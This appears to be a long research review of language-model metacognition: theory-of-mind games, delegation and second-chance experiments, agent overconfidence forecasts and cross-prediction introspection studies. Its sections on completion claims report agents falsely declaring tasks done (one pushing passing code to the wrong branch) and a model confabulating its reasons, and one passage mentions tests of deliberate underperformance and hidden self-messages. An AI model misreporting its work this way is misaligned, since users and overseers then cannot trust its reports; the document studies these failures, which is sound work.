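When models could write out their reasoning before acting, even older ones did well on the tasks about other players, several recent ones reached human level on Self Knowledge, and the best did almost perfectly on every task. Before choosing an action, the models typically restate what each player has seen, so they write their own version of the notes that helped Li and colleagues' bomb-defusing agents.

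The biggest improvement was in not telling people things unnecessarily. In one scenario, C puts an orange in the bag, then B leaves, then C leaves, and B will have to name what is in it. Without a reasoning trace, Claude Opus 4.6 spent half a point telling B about the orange. With a trace, it noted that B had seen the orange go in, and passed.

Models with traces also lied to opponents more often and more usefully. A lie is worth half a point only if the opponent would otherwise answer correctly, so lying well requires knowing what the opponent believes. The most recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests this may be because of how the companies train their models' character.

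On Self Knowledge, traces in the first person ("I left the room") led to the right action more often than traces in the second person ("you left the room"). Ackerman thinks the first person may trigger some real self-modelling. The wording could instead be a by-product of how the model treats the task, since a trace that keeps the prompt's "you" may come from a model that is summarising a story and is therefore less likely to consider what the story left out. To separate these explanations, one could write the opening words of the trace for the model, in the first or second person, and see whether its choice changed.

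The wording doesn't settle the matter. Ackerman prints three traces in which DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, handles almost identical scenarios. In one, it writes in the first person and asks B. In another, it writes in the second person and passes. In the third, it writes in the first person and notes several times that C or D could have removed the brick, but still passes.

Adding changes of belief lowered the scores of models with traces on the tasks about others, as it had without traces, but not on Self Knowledge. Ackerman sees this as a hint that models with traces solve the self task without tracking their own state through the scene. They may not need to track it, because however often A comes and goes, it only has to check whether it is outside at the end and whether B is still in the room.

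### Telling the model what it knows, and asking it

Ackerman ran two further experiments to find out where the failure occurs. In one, he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. If A had stayed in the room, he wrote that A knew what was in the container. If A had left, he gave the contents at the time A left and added that things can happen while A is away. The rules and payoffs stayed the same, and the models still had to act without a reasoning trace.

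The average Self Knowledge score of seven of the more capable models rose from 53.2 to 91.9 per cent. Six of them scored 100 per cent, while DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 60.0 to 43.3. The seven weakest models that were still available rose only from 39.3 to 48.9 per cent, which is no better than chance, even though they answered almost every comprehension question correctly. Of these, only Kimi K2 improved consistently. So a capable model can choose the right action once it is told what it does and does not know, but seems to fail at working this out from the story. A weak model may fail at either step.

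The list makes the task very easy, though. When A should pass, the list uses the word "know", and when A should ask, it includes a reminder that things can happen. A model could respond to the reminder without learning anything about its own position.

In the other experiment, Ackerman kept the story but replaced the choice of action with a question. He asked whether A knew for certain what the container held, whether B knew for certain, and what B believed it held. The last question is a version of the Sally-Anne task, and he asked it only where B's belief was false. These are the average scores, without traces:

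| | Capable models, by action | Capable models, by answer | Weakest models, by action | Weakest models, by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What A knows | 53.2% | 61.5% | 39.3% | 73.8% |
| What B knows | 89.3% | 95.0% | 44.0% | 86.4% |
| What B falsely believes | – | 99.7% | – | 78.6% |

The capable models almost never misjudged B's false belief, but most of them wasted points telling B things that B already believed. Riemer and colleagues found the same gap between predicting and adapting in rock, paper, scissors. The models were poor both at judging what they themselves knew and at acting on it. If they always said so when they knew something, a score of 61.5 per cent means they admitted uncertainty in less than a quarter of the cases where they should have.

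Oddly, the weakest models did better than the capable ones on the question about themselves. Capable models may expect more strongly that a story will mention whatever matters, but Ackerman's data can't confirm this.

### Whether passing is a mistake

Ackerman counts passing as wrong whenever A has left and others remain, but the payoffs don't always support him. Suppose A last saw an apple in the box, and the probability that it is still there is p. If A passes and answers "apple", the team earns p points on average. If A asks B, and B tells the truth, the team earns

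1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Asking is therefore the better choice only if p is below 0.5. An agent that puts the chance of a change at 30 per cent expects 0.7 points from passing, so it should pass. If it thinks B might mislead it one time in ten, asking is worth only 0.4 points, which strengthens the case for passing. Ackerman says he chose the point values arbitrarily.

The problem appears in some scenarios of the True vs False Belief task, where B leaves the room, nothing relevant changes, and B will give the right answer. If it had been B's turn, Ackerman's scoring would have required B to ask, even though B would have earned a full point by passing.

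The tasks about B don't have this difficulty. A has watched everything and knows whether B is right, so A knows whether telling B would gain or waste half a point. On Self Knowledge, the right action depends on how likely a change is, and the prompt doesn't give that probability.

The models do sometimes reason about the payoffs. In its first-person failure, DeepSeek-R1 works out that asking would earn half a point and that passing would earn a full point if nothing had changed, then decides that probably nothing had. Ackerman marks this wrong, though the argument is reasonable. The successful traces are not much more rigorous. In one, DeepSeek-R1 asks B because half a point is better than guessing wrong and getting nothing, which compares asking with the worst result of passing instead of the average one.

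The second-person failure is harder to excuse. DeepSeek-R1 quotes the rule that the description omits whatever happens while A is absent, but a few lines later it concludes that nothing changed because the description mentions no changes.

The verbal questions are the best evidence that payoffs don't explain the whole failure. A model that passed because it had weighed the odds should still say that it doesn't know for certain what is in the box, since there is no penalty for saying so. The capable models usually said that they did know. The results with the list of states also suggest that payoffs aren't the whole explanation, because the models began to ask even though the penalty for asking hadn't changed. But the list also reminded them that things can happen, which might have made them think a change was more likely.

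The human results help less. People evidently understood the task as Ackerman intended, since they did about as well on Self Knowledge as on the other tasks. But they played the scenarios one after another, so they could see how often objects moved and work out that some scenarios were meant to make them ask. The models saw each scenario with no memory of the others. People also had time to think, which makes them more comparable to the models with traces. Ackerman also suspects that his participants were more intelligent and attentive than most people.

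Changing the penalty for asking would be a more direct test. If asking lost the model 0.1 points, it would raise the expected score whenever p was below 0.9. A model should then start to ask if it had passed for good reasons under the old penalty, but keep passing if it had failed to notice its own uncertainty.

### Whether the difficulty is about oneself

Besides their payoffs, the tasks differ in what the story includes. The story describes the change that makes B's information out of date, but it describes no change when A's information might be out of date, because A was outside. The model therefore has to notice B's ignorance from a described event, but its own from missing information. The verbal questions have the same difference, so they can't show that models find it harder to reason about their own minds than about other people's.

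A fairer comparison would change only the person and keep the same gap. The prompt could describe what a player called Alice sees, have her leave, and ask whether Alice knows for certain what is in the box. If models answered no about Alice and yes about themselves, their problem would be applying the rules to themselves. If they answered yes about both, their problem would be treating a description as complete, a habit they could easily have learned from fiction, where objects seldom move without the narrator mentioning it.

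Most of the capable models unnecessarily told an absent B what a container held, even when the story described no change. This is some indirect evidence that they didn't need to read about a change to treat B as lacking information, though they may simply tend to help a teammate who has to answer.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a two-player coordination game. When the players had different information, the errors in the models' reasoning traces mostly concerned what the other player knew rather than what the model itself knew. In a harder condition, models often chose a word that related to themselves while ignoring or inventing facts about what the other player knew. Ackerman's result therefore reflects a specific weakness in recognizing that one's knowledge may have expired, rather than a general weakness in tracking one's own knowledge. The result is strongest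 in models that have no room to reason in writing.

### Children who think they know

Ackerman compares the models to young children, citing Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012), in *Escape From Metaignorance*. They showed each child two toys, hid one of them in a box behind a screen, and asked whether the child knew which toy was inside. They also tried the experiment without showing any toys beforehand, and with the child looking into the box. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from 92 children, where the correct answer is "no" in the first two columns and "yes" in the last:

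| Age | Saw no toys | Saw two toys, one then hidden | Saw the toy in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (one or more just under) | 96.9% | 21.9% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 31.3% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 35.0% | 100% |
| 6 | 95.3% | 92.9% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 94.8% | 100% |

Even three-year-olds could say they didn't know when they had no idea what the toy might be. But until about six, most children who had seen the two toys insisted they knew which one was in the box, even when the experimenter asked whether they were just guessing.

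The children may have considered a one-in-two guess safe enough to count as knowledge. To test this, Rohwer and colleagues ran a second experiment with 101 children and varied the number of toys from two to ten. With ten toys, a guess would be wrong nine times out of ten, but children claimed to know the answer about as often as before. Rohwer and colleagues conclude that when a plausible answer comes easily to mind, young children feel able to answer and mistake this feeling for knowledge, without asking themselves how they could have found out.

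A model that has read about C putting an apple in the box also has an answer ready, and might make the same mistake. If so, it should ask much more readily about a container it has never seen anyone fill, but the Self Knowledge task has no such scenario. The comparison is also inexact because a child who has seen two toys cannot know which one is in the box, whereas A saw the apple go in and may well be right that it is still there.

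Recent work also suggests that children's answers depend on who is asking. In *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* (Meyer, Proft and colleagues, 2026), the question came from a partner who needed the child's advice to win a sticker. Three-year-olds who hadn't seen which of three animals was in the box admitted it on 81 per cent of trials in one version and 63 per cent in another, compared with 22 per cent in the study by Rohwer and colleagues. When the experimenter who had hidden the animal asked instead, the figure fell to 45 per cent. However, the difference between the two closely matched versions was not statistically significant, so something else about the new procedure must have helped as well. For example, a practice session had taught the children with partners that it was acceptable not to know.

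Children also master the two skills in a different order from the models. *Introspection Plays an Early Role in Children's Explicit Theory of Mind Development*, a study of 236 children, found that they could report their own knowledge about seven months before they could correctly attribute knowledge to someone else. Without a reasoning trace, GPT-5.2-chat can attribute knowledge to others but cannot report its own.

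Young children can act on uncertainty that they fail to report, whereas Ackerman's weakest models were much better at reporting their uncertainty than at acting on it. In *Young Children’s Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, as Meyer and colleagues summarise it, three- and four-year-olds held back from informing another person more often when they hadn't seen which object was in the box, even though they told the experimenter that they knew.

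### What success would show

A model can solve the self task without privileged access. Every step from the apple to the question for B comes from the prompt, so a second model with the same prompt could work out just as well that A should ask. A model that succeeds has applied to itself the general rule that a player who is outside doesn't see what happens inside. This is theory of mind applied to oneself, which Song and colleagues would not count as introspection.

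Introspection would hardly help the language model. The "you" who leaves the room is a character in the prompt, and the model has to assess that character's position. Even if the model could read its own activations perfectly, it would find there what it had read in the prompt, that C put an apple in the box. It would still need the rules of the game to conclude that the apple might be gone.

The failure bears more directly on the inferential account of self-knowledge, which predicts similar accuracy about oneself and others. GPT-5.2-chat was right 98.3 per cent of the time about B and 50.0 per cent of the time about itself. A defender could reply that the model has a single ability but doesn't always apply it to itself, which would explain why a page of writing is enough to close the gap in the best models. The comparison with Alice would help here too, because the account predicts no difference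 between her and "you".

Success would not prove that a model represents anyone's mind, either. Riemer and colleagues point out that, at least in reinforcement learning, a program with no explicit model of other agents can in principle behave exactly like one that has such a model. A program would get full marks on the scenario with the apple if it asked B whenever the text included "You leave the room" and B stayed behind. To rule out such shortcuts, researchers have to vary the scenarios, as Ackerman did by adding changes of belief, or look inside the network, where probes have found some evidence of belief states.

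Agents can face the same problem at work. A programming agent might read a file, spend an hour on something else, and then edit the file from memory, though a teammate could have changed it in the meantime. Checking usually carries a far smaller penalty here than in Ackerman's game. If the effort of rereading the file is a hundredth of the value of a correct edit, rereading is worthwhile whenever the chance of a relevant change is above 1 per cent. An agent that behaved like the models without traces would skip the check, but its developer could have the harness compare the file's modification time with the time the agent last read it, and automatically return the new version if the file had changed.

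## Answering a question or handing it to a teammate

In the Ask, Tell and Pass game, the prompt contains everything a model needs to judge its own position. But no prompt lists what a model learned in training, so the model must judge some other way whether it can answer, say, a chemistry question. Its activations might hold information about this that an outside observer lacks. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman used two games to look for signs of such information.

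### The rule for delegating

The Delegate Game has two phases. First, the prompt lists 50 questions with the model's own answers and marks which questions a simulated teammate got right. It may or may not include which of the model's answers were right. The model then gets new questions from the same set and either answers each one or delegates it to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible.

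Let p be the model's chance of answering a question correctly and q the teammate's. Answering earns p points on average and delegating earns q, so the model should delegate whenever p < q.

Suppose the teammate got 30 of the 50 questions right, so q is about 0.6:

| Question | Model's chance of being right | Better choice | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Answer | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | Answer | 0.7 |
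| 3 | 0.4 | Delegate | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | Delegate | 0.6 |

The team earns 2.8 points on average with the rule, compared with 2.3 for always answering and 2.4 for always delegating. If the model overestimates its chances by 0.25 on every question, it still ranks the questions perfectly, but it puts its chance on question 3 at 0.65 and answers it instead of delegating. The team's average then drops to 2.6.

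Good estimates should therefore be well calibrated, and they should discriminate, which means being higher for successes than for failures. Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A model that gave its average success rate for every question would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its estimates would be useless for choosing between questions.

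The rule also treats the teammate as equally good at every question. If the same questions are hard for both, the model should compare its own chance of answering a given question correctly with the teammate's chance on that question, which it can estimate only roughly from the first phase.

### Judging the question instead of oneself

An agent can follow the rule without knowing anything special about itself. For example, it can delegate a question about the exact running time of an obscure song because almost anyone would get it wrong. Delegating for this reason, the agent will tend to hand off the questions it would have got wrong, but any observer who read the questions would tend to pick out the same ones.

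To separate this strategy from the use of an internal signal, Ackerman had each model answer all the questions in a baseline test and then calculated partial correlations. A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related once a third has been accounted for. Let x be whether the model chose to answer, y whether it was right in the baseline test, and z how easy the question looks. Then

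r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose apparent ease correlates at 0.6 with answering and at 0.5 with being right. If answering and being right correlate at 0.3, apparent ease accounts for the whole correlation, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the partial correlation is 0. If they correlate at 0.5, the partial correlation is about 0.29, and something besides apparent ease must connect them.

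Ackerman controlled for several cues at once, including a question's topic, its length and, for the science questions, how hard people had rated it. For some models, he also included the model's own estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

The method controls only for the cues that the experimenter measured. A model might have learned in training that systems like it do badly at a certain kind of question, and its decisions would then seem to come from an internal signal. Ackerman doubts that this explains everything, because models from several companies succeeded, some on obscure facts that developers probably didn't train them to be cautious about. Still, a partial correlation can't establish privileged access, since another model might also know the first model's weaknesses.

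### Weak and uneven signs of an internal signal

Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025. He used 447 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and 500 short-answer factual questions from SimpleQA. He also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, to separate the effect of the kind of question from the effect of the answer format.

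Many models were more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong, even after controlling for the other cues. But the highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, so correctness explained at most 9 per cent of the variation in decisions that the other cues did not explain. Few models showed the effect on all four sets, though newer models generally did better.

Correctness is a blunt measure of confidence, because a model can be confidently wrong. For models that report the probabilities of their answers, Ackerman also used the entropy of those probabilities on the multiple-choice questions:

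H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when a model puts all the probability on one option, and 2 when it divides it equally among four. When entropy was used instead of correctness, the partial correlation for the best model was almost 0.5. The model can't use these probabilities while it is choosing, since they come out of the last layer, but an earlier layer may hold information that correlates with them.

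A model could produce this result without assessing itself. If it can reply with A, B, C, D or a letter for "teammate", it may choose the teammate letter simply because none of the other options has much support. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer, and then saw the question again. The effect was smaller but generally remained. Even this version doesn't show self-monitoring as Singh and colleagues define it, because uncertainty could influence the decision without any part of the network representing it as uncertainty.

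Apparent difficulty often predicted the decisions at least as well as the model's own confidence did. Models also frequently misjudged how it related to their own accuracy. Nearly 30 per cent of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at such questions.

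Almost all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even to one with a perfect record. OpenAI's models were generally too inclined to answer, GPT-5 most of all. Ackerman suspects this habit came from their training. Grok 3 had the opposite bias. It handed questions to a teammate who had got only 5 of 50 right, sometimes adding the answer it would have given.

Claude Opus 4.1's explanations look like confabulation. It had no feedback on its own answers, but it claimed to have got 22 per cent right when explaining a decision to delegate and 64 per cent when explaining a decision to answer.

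A team benefits from this kind of choice only if it does better than its stronger member would alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to achieve this, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most cases the team did substantially worse than its stronger member.

### Anticipating one's own answer

A model might know that it can answer a question but not know what its answer will be. In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman showed models questions from the baseline test, told them (truthfully or not) that their earlier answer was wrong, and asked for a different one without showing them the earlier answer. A model that can silently work out what it would say can avoid repeating it.

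Models also change their answers when a prompt changes slightly, so he ran a neutral version that said the earlier response had got lost. If g is the share of answers a model changes in the game and n the share it changes in the neutral version, its score is

(g − n) / (1 − n).

A model that changes 50 per cent of its answers in the game and 20 per cent in the neutral version scores 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The best models changed their answers about half as much as they should have.

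Some of them may have done so without anticipating anything. Ackerman considered three other strategies and checked for signs of each:

- **Choosing at random.** A model that did this would be right no more often than chance on questions it had first got wrong. Nearly all the models did better.
- **Choosing an implausible option.** Such a model would not favour the option it had ranked second in the baseline test.
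- **Adding noise.** This would raise the entropy of the model's answers.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini succeeded on both multiple-choice sets in a way that none of these strategies could explain. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the experiments, when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it switched to its former second choice 57 per cent of the time on the science questions and 71 per cent on the factual ones. Picking at random from the three remaining options would give 33 per cent.

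But a model could pass these checks by reasoning about the question. If it is told that an earlier answer was wrong, it might infer that the most tempting option is wrong and choose the next most plausible. Another model could do the same if it were told that someone else had answered incorrectly.

The pattern of changes also doesn't look much like self-simulation. All the models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, whereas a model that simulated itself should find it easiest to avoid the answers it was surest to give. Because different models did well in the two games, Ackerman concludes that judging one's confidence and anticipating one's answer are separate skills.

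### Forecasts before, during and after a long task

Agents often have to judge whether they will finish a job, which depends on many decisions they haven't made yet. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Another agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, while it was under way, and after seeing the finished patch, the proposed change to the code. In a further version, the prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs. These are the average estimates:

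| Model | Actual success | Before starting | After 75% of the steps | Reviewing the patch | Looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished patch didn't help the models distinguish successes from failures. The AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 afterwards, though the differences are too small to be reliable with only 100 tasks. In one case, an agent estimated a 45 per cent chance of success beforehand because it recognised that the task depended on a setting it couldn't name exactly. The reviewer found the patch plausible and estimated 82 per cent, but the patch failed.

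Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence as it worked, but the drop was of little use as a warning of failure, because its estimates fell by an average of 46 points on tasks that succeeded and 38 on tasks that failed. Agreement between models was also a poor guide. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction for 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

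Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found overconfidence in every model they tested. When models gave a new estimate after each step of SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, the reverse of what happened with Opus 4.5.

In another experiment, they offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure lost $1, so a contract with a chance p of success was worth

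p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

dollars on average, and a model should accept it only if p was above 0.5. The contracts were chosen so that the model could complete about half of them. By the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling which ones it could complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were approximately rational given their estimates. Their main problem was that the estimates were too high.

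Even the models of late 2026 could be overconfident about long tasks. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8 per cent of individual steps but completed only 18.5 per cent of its attempts at whole tasks, so an agent that judged its chances by how each step was going could easily overestimate them. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1 per cent of its attempts but completed 27.5 per cent of the tasks at least once in four tries. Success therefore depends a lot on how a particular attempt goes, which limits how accurate any forecast made beforehand can be.

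### Claims that the work is finished

Most agents finish by reporting that the task is done, without giving a probability. How much a user learns from that report depends on how often the agent succeeds anyway. In *CURA* (2026), an agent built on qwen3.7-plus was right in 80.7 per cent of its claims to have completed a computer task. But it completed 80.3 per cent of all the tasks, so the user learned almost nothing from a claim of success. A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, was right in 44.9 per cent of its claims, but those claims were more informative because it completed only 31.3 per cent of the tasks. It also reported failure 142 times, while the stronger agent never did.

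Agents can run checks and still fail to check what matters. One agent in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) passed 225 tests, uploaded its code and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the code to the wrong branch, so the user didn't get the change they had asked for.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured this problem in ten agents that work through a command line. They reconstructed each agent's first complete solution, tested it, and compared the result with the agent's verdict. The agents almost always checked their work. When they reported an error, they were right 92.65 per cent of the time, but they found only 61.43 per cent of the wrong solutions. When they found no error, the solution was right only 51.52 per cent of the time.

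That last figure is so low largely because most of the first solutions were wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 solutions are right. At the rates Luo and colleagues report, an agent passes about 27 of these and 27 of the 70 wrong ones, so half of the solutions it passes are right. If 80 of the 100 were right, the agent would pass about 72 right solutions and 8 wrong ones at the same rates, so about 90 per cent of the solutions it passed would be right.

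Checking was still worthwhile. The agents repaired about half of the errors they found, and their work after the first solution raised their success rate by an average of 25.4 percentage points.

Some newer agents make more reliable claims of success. On the robot-manipulation tasks in *CodeActionBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts (15.0 per cent), compared with 34.2 and 26.8 per cent for two other agents. Of its 57 claims of success, 54 were right. But these figures come from only 75 attempts at one kind of task.

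### Asking another agent to review the work

A separate reviewer isn't necessarily more objective. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment hadn't written the patches, but they were still badly overconfident. Telling them to look for bugs lowered their estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, while Gemini's and Claude's fell more for bad ones, though neither difference was statistically significant.

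One possible reason is that a copy shares the author's blind spots. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models tended to accept wrong solutions that they or a related model had produced, and reviewers less similar to the author were more reliable. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes the same tendency in answers to questions about medical images, where models favoured their own wrong answers more than a general preference for their own work could explain.

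Using a different model as the reviewer has limited benefit. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the best reviewer from another model family had an F1 score of 32.3 per cent, compared with 27.1 per cent for ordinary self-review. A smaller reviewer scored 27.0 per cent with one prompt and 24.0 per cent with another. The choice of reviewer may therefore matter more than its independence, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

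A reviewer's accuracy also depends on what it can see. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) compared an agent's own verdicts with those of a separate judge. When the measure of success was hidden, both mistook useless edits for progress, the judge in 44 per cent of cases. When the task was to build a web form that met five visible requirements, the judge stopped making this mistake, while the agent still accepted all of its own useless edits. A designer can therefore often gain more by giving the reviewer a test to run than by looking for a more sceptical reviewer.

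### Using an agent's own estimate in a team

Before using an agent's estimates to decide who does a task, the designer needs to compare past estimates with results. GPT-5.2-Codex estimates its chance of success at 73 per cent on average, but its real success rate is 35 per cent. If it had a teammate that completes 60 per cent of the same tasks, it would keep the work based on its estimate, and the team would complete about 25 fewer tasks in every 100.

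Correcting for overconfidence is fairly easy. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the GPT reviewer's estimates to fit the actual results, and the average gap between stated confidence and success fell from 42 points to 1. Asking the reviewer to find bugs left a gap of 30. But rescaling doesn't make an agent better at telling its successes from its failures. With an AUROC of 0.58, most of the corrected estimates would stay close to 35 per cent, and the team should give almost every task to the teammate. An estimate for an individual task is useful only if it separates successes from failures well enough to change some of these decisions. Otherwise, the agent's measured success rate on similar tasks is a better guide.

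A designer with access to the model's activations may not need its stated confidence. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained classifiers on the activations of three small open models. The classifiers predicted success better than measures based on the models' output. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that activations also carry some information about how future edits will turn out, though less for edits further ahead.

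Training can improve the stated estimates too. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give its confidence c at every step. The reward for each estimate was

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. Honesty pays under this rule. If the true chance is 0.3, saying 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while saying 0.9 earns 0.43.

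On recorded attempts at three kinds of task, the AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a simple formula using only the step number and the length of the output did as well or better on two of the three, probably because longer attempts tend to fail. So Hathidara also compared different attempts at the same task. The trained agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less able to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Such an estimate could help a team decide who should take on a task, but would be a poor guide to when an agent should give up.

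## Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

Hathidara compared a model's forecasts of its own failures with those of a simple formula. A stronger baseline would be a second language model that had learned from the same record of the first one's behaviour. If the first model still predicted itself better, it might be using information that the record doesn't contain. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this comparison, which they call cross-prediction, to test for introspection.

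### Training two models to predict one

The test uses questions about hypothetical behaviour. For example, a model given the prompt "Laos, Peru, Fiji" continues the list with "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask it to suppose it had received that prompt and to name the second character of its response. The right answer is "o". They ask for a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the word "suppose" and continue the list. The model must answer without a reasoning trace.

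The experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers collect a model's answers to a large number of prompts, always taking the most likely answer.
2. They extract properties of these answers, such as the first word, the second character, whether a number is even, or whether the model chose the option that makes more money.
3. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on about 30,000 hypothetical questions with the correct answers. The result is M1.
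4. The training slightly changes how the model behaves, so they record M1's new answers. They then fine-tune a different model, M2, on the same number and mix of questions about M1.
5. They ask both models about M1's behaviour on six kinds of prompt that neither saw in training.

The properties stay the same from training to testing, but the prompts change. A model that has learned to predict the second characters of countries might have to predict the second characters of animals. These are the results for two of the models:

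| Model to predict | Its own accuracy before training | Its own accuracy after training | The other model's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a general difference in ability can't explain the result. More training data would probably not have helped GPT-4o. When Binder and colleagues varied the amount, its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than the model it was compared with.

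M1 might have started with more knowledge about itself, perhaps memorised from its original training. Binder and colleagues doubt this because, before the extra training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. But those models refused to answer about half of the hypothetical questions, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong, so the low starting scores partly reflect an unwillingness to answer.

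### Calibration and changed behaviour

The training data include only M1's most likely answers, so they contain no direct information about how often it would give other answers. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. If it is well calibrated about itself, it should predict "a" as the second character 70 per cent of the time and "e" 30 per cent.

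To test this, Binder and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For sequences of animals, predicted and actual frequencies differed by an average of 23.0 percentage points for an untrained model, 21.3 for a model trained on another model's behaviour, and 8.7 for a model trained on its own. Llama improved less on other properties. Even so, it is hard to see how the model trained on its own behaviour could have learned the frequencies of its less likely answers from data that left them out.

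In another experiment, the researchers changed the behaviour that the self-trained GPT-4o had learned to predict by fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. On prompts where this changed GPT-4o's answer, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. The figures were 76.0 and 24.0 per cent for ethical choices, and 24.9 and 18.3 per cent for the third character.

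A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old answers. But this experiment had no second model for comparison, so it is only indirect evidence of privileged access. An outside model that saw the same 1,000 answers might also have predicted some of the changes.

### Where the advantage disappears

Binder and colleagues found an advantage only for properties of short answers. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of their response, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether a film review they wrote would be positive.

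Llama could predict some of its own behaviour, but no better than another model could. Chatbots sometimes abandon their first answer when people ask "Are you sure?" Llama learned to predict with 74.5 per cent accuracy whether it would do this, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 76.5 per cent.

The training also did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. On a broad set of questions about the models and their circumstances, the models improved only at predicting their own tokens, a task very similar to the training. They became no better at coordinating with copies of themselves, deliberately underperforming, or hiding messages in text for themselves to decode. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks the models succeeded at have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know the second character of a model's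 answer can run the model.

The published version, *Looking Inward* (2025), limits the claim to "privileged access to one's own behavior". It also notes that M2's failure to predict a fact doesn't prove that the fact couldn't be worked out from the data, because a better outside model might succeed.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and in many other ways, so GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly simply because it is a different kind of model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a fair test should compare a model's predictions about itself with those of a very similar model. They examined 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

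They first measured what each model knew about grammar from the probabilities it gave to sentences. For a pair such as "The keys are on the table" (S₁) and "The keys is on the table" (S₂), the model's direct preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

They then asked the model, in eight wordings, which sentence was better English or whether each was acceptable. The model's stated preference, ΔMeta, is how strongly it favoured the answer that meant S₁. If a model can introspect on its sentence probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match a near twin's.

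Song, Mahowald and Hu measured similarity between models in two ways. They ranked models by origin, from most to least similar: the model itself, a version with a different random start, a version with or without training to follow instructions, another model of the same family, and any other model. They also measured the correlation between two models' direct preferences, which doesn't depend on any text the models produce.

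Suppose that model A has a near twin, B, and that C is unrelated. Suppose also that the correlations are as follows:

| Model whose direct preferences are compared with A's | Similarity to A | Correlation with A's stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A itself | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| B, a near twin | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| C, an unrelated model | 0.2 | 0.17 |

A's statements match B's probabilities as well as they match A's own, so they probably come from knowledge of English that the twins share. Someone who compared only A and C would miss this and conclude that A has some special access to its own probabilities. To show introspection, A's statements would have to correlate clearly better with A's probabilities than with B's.

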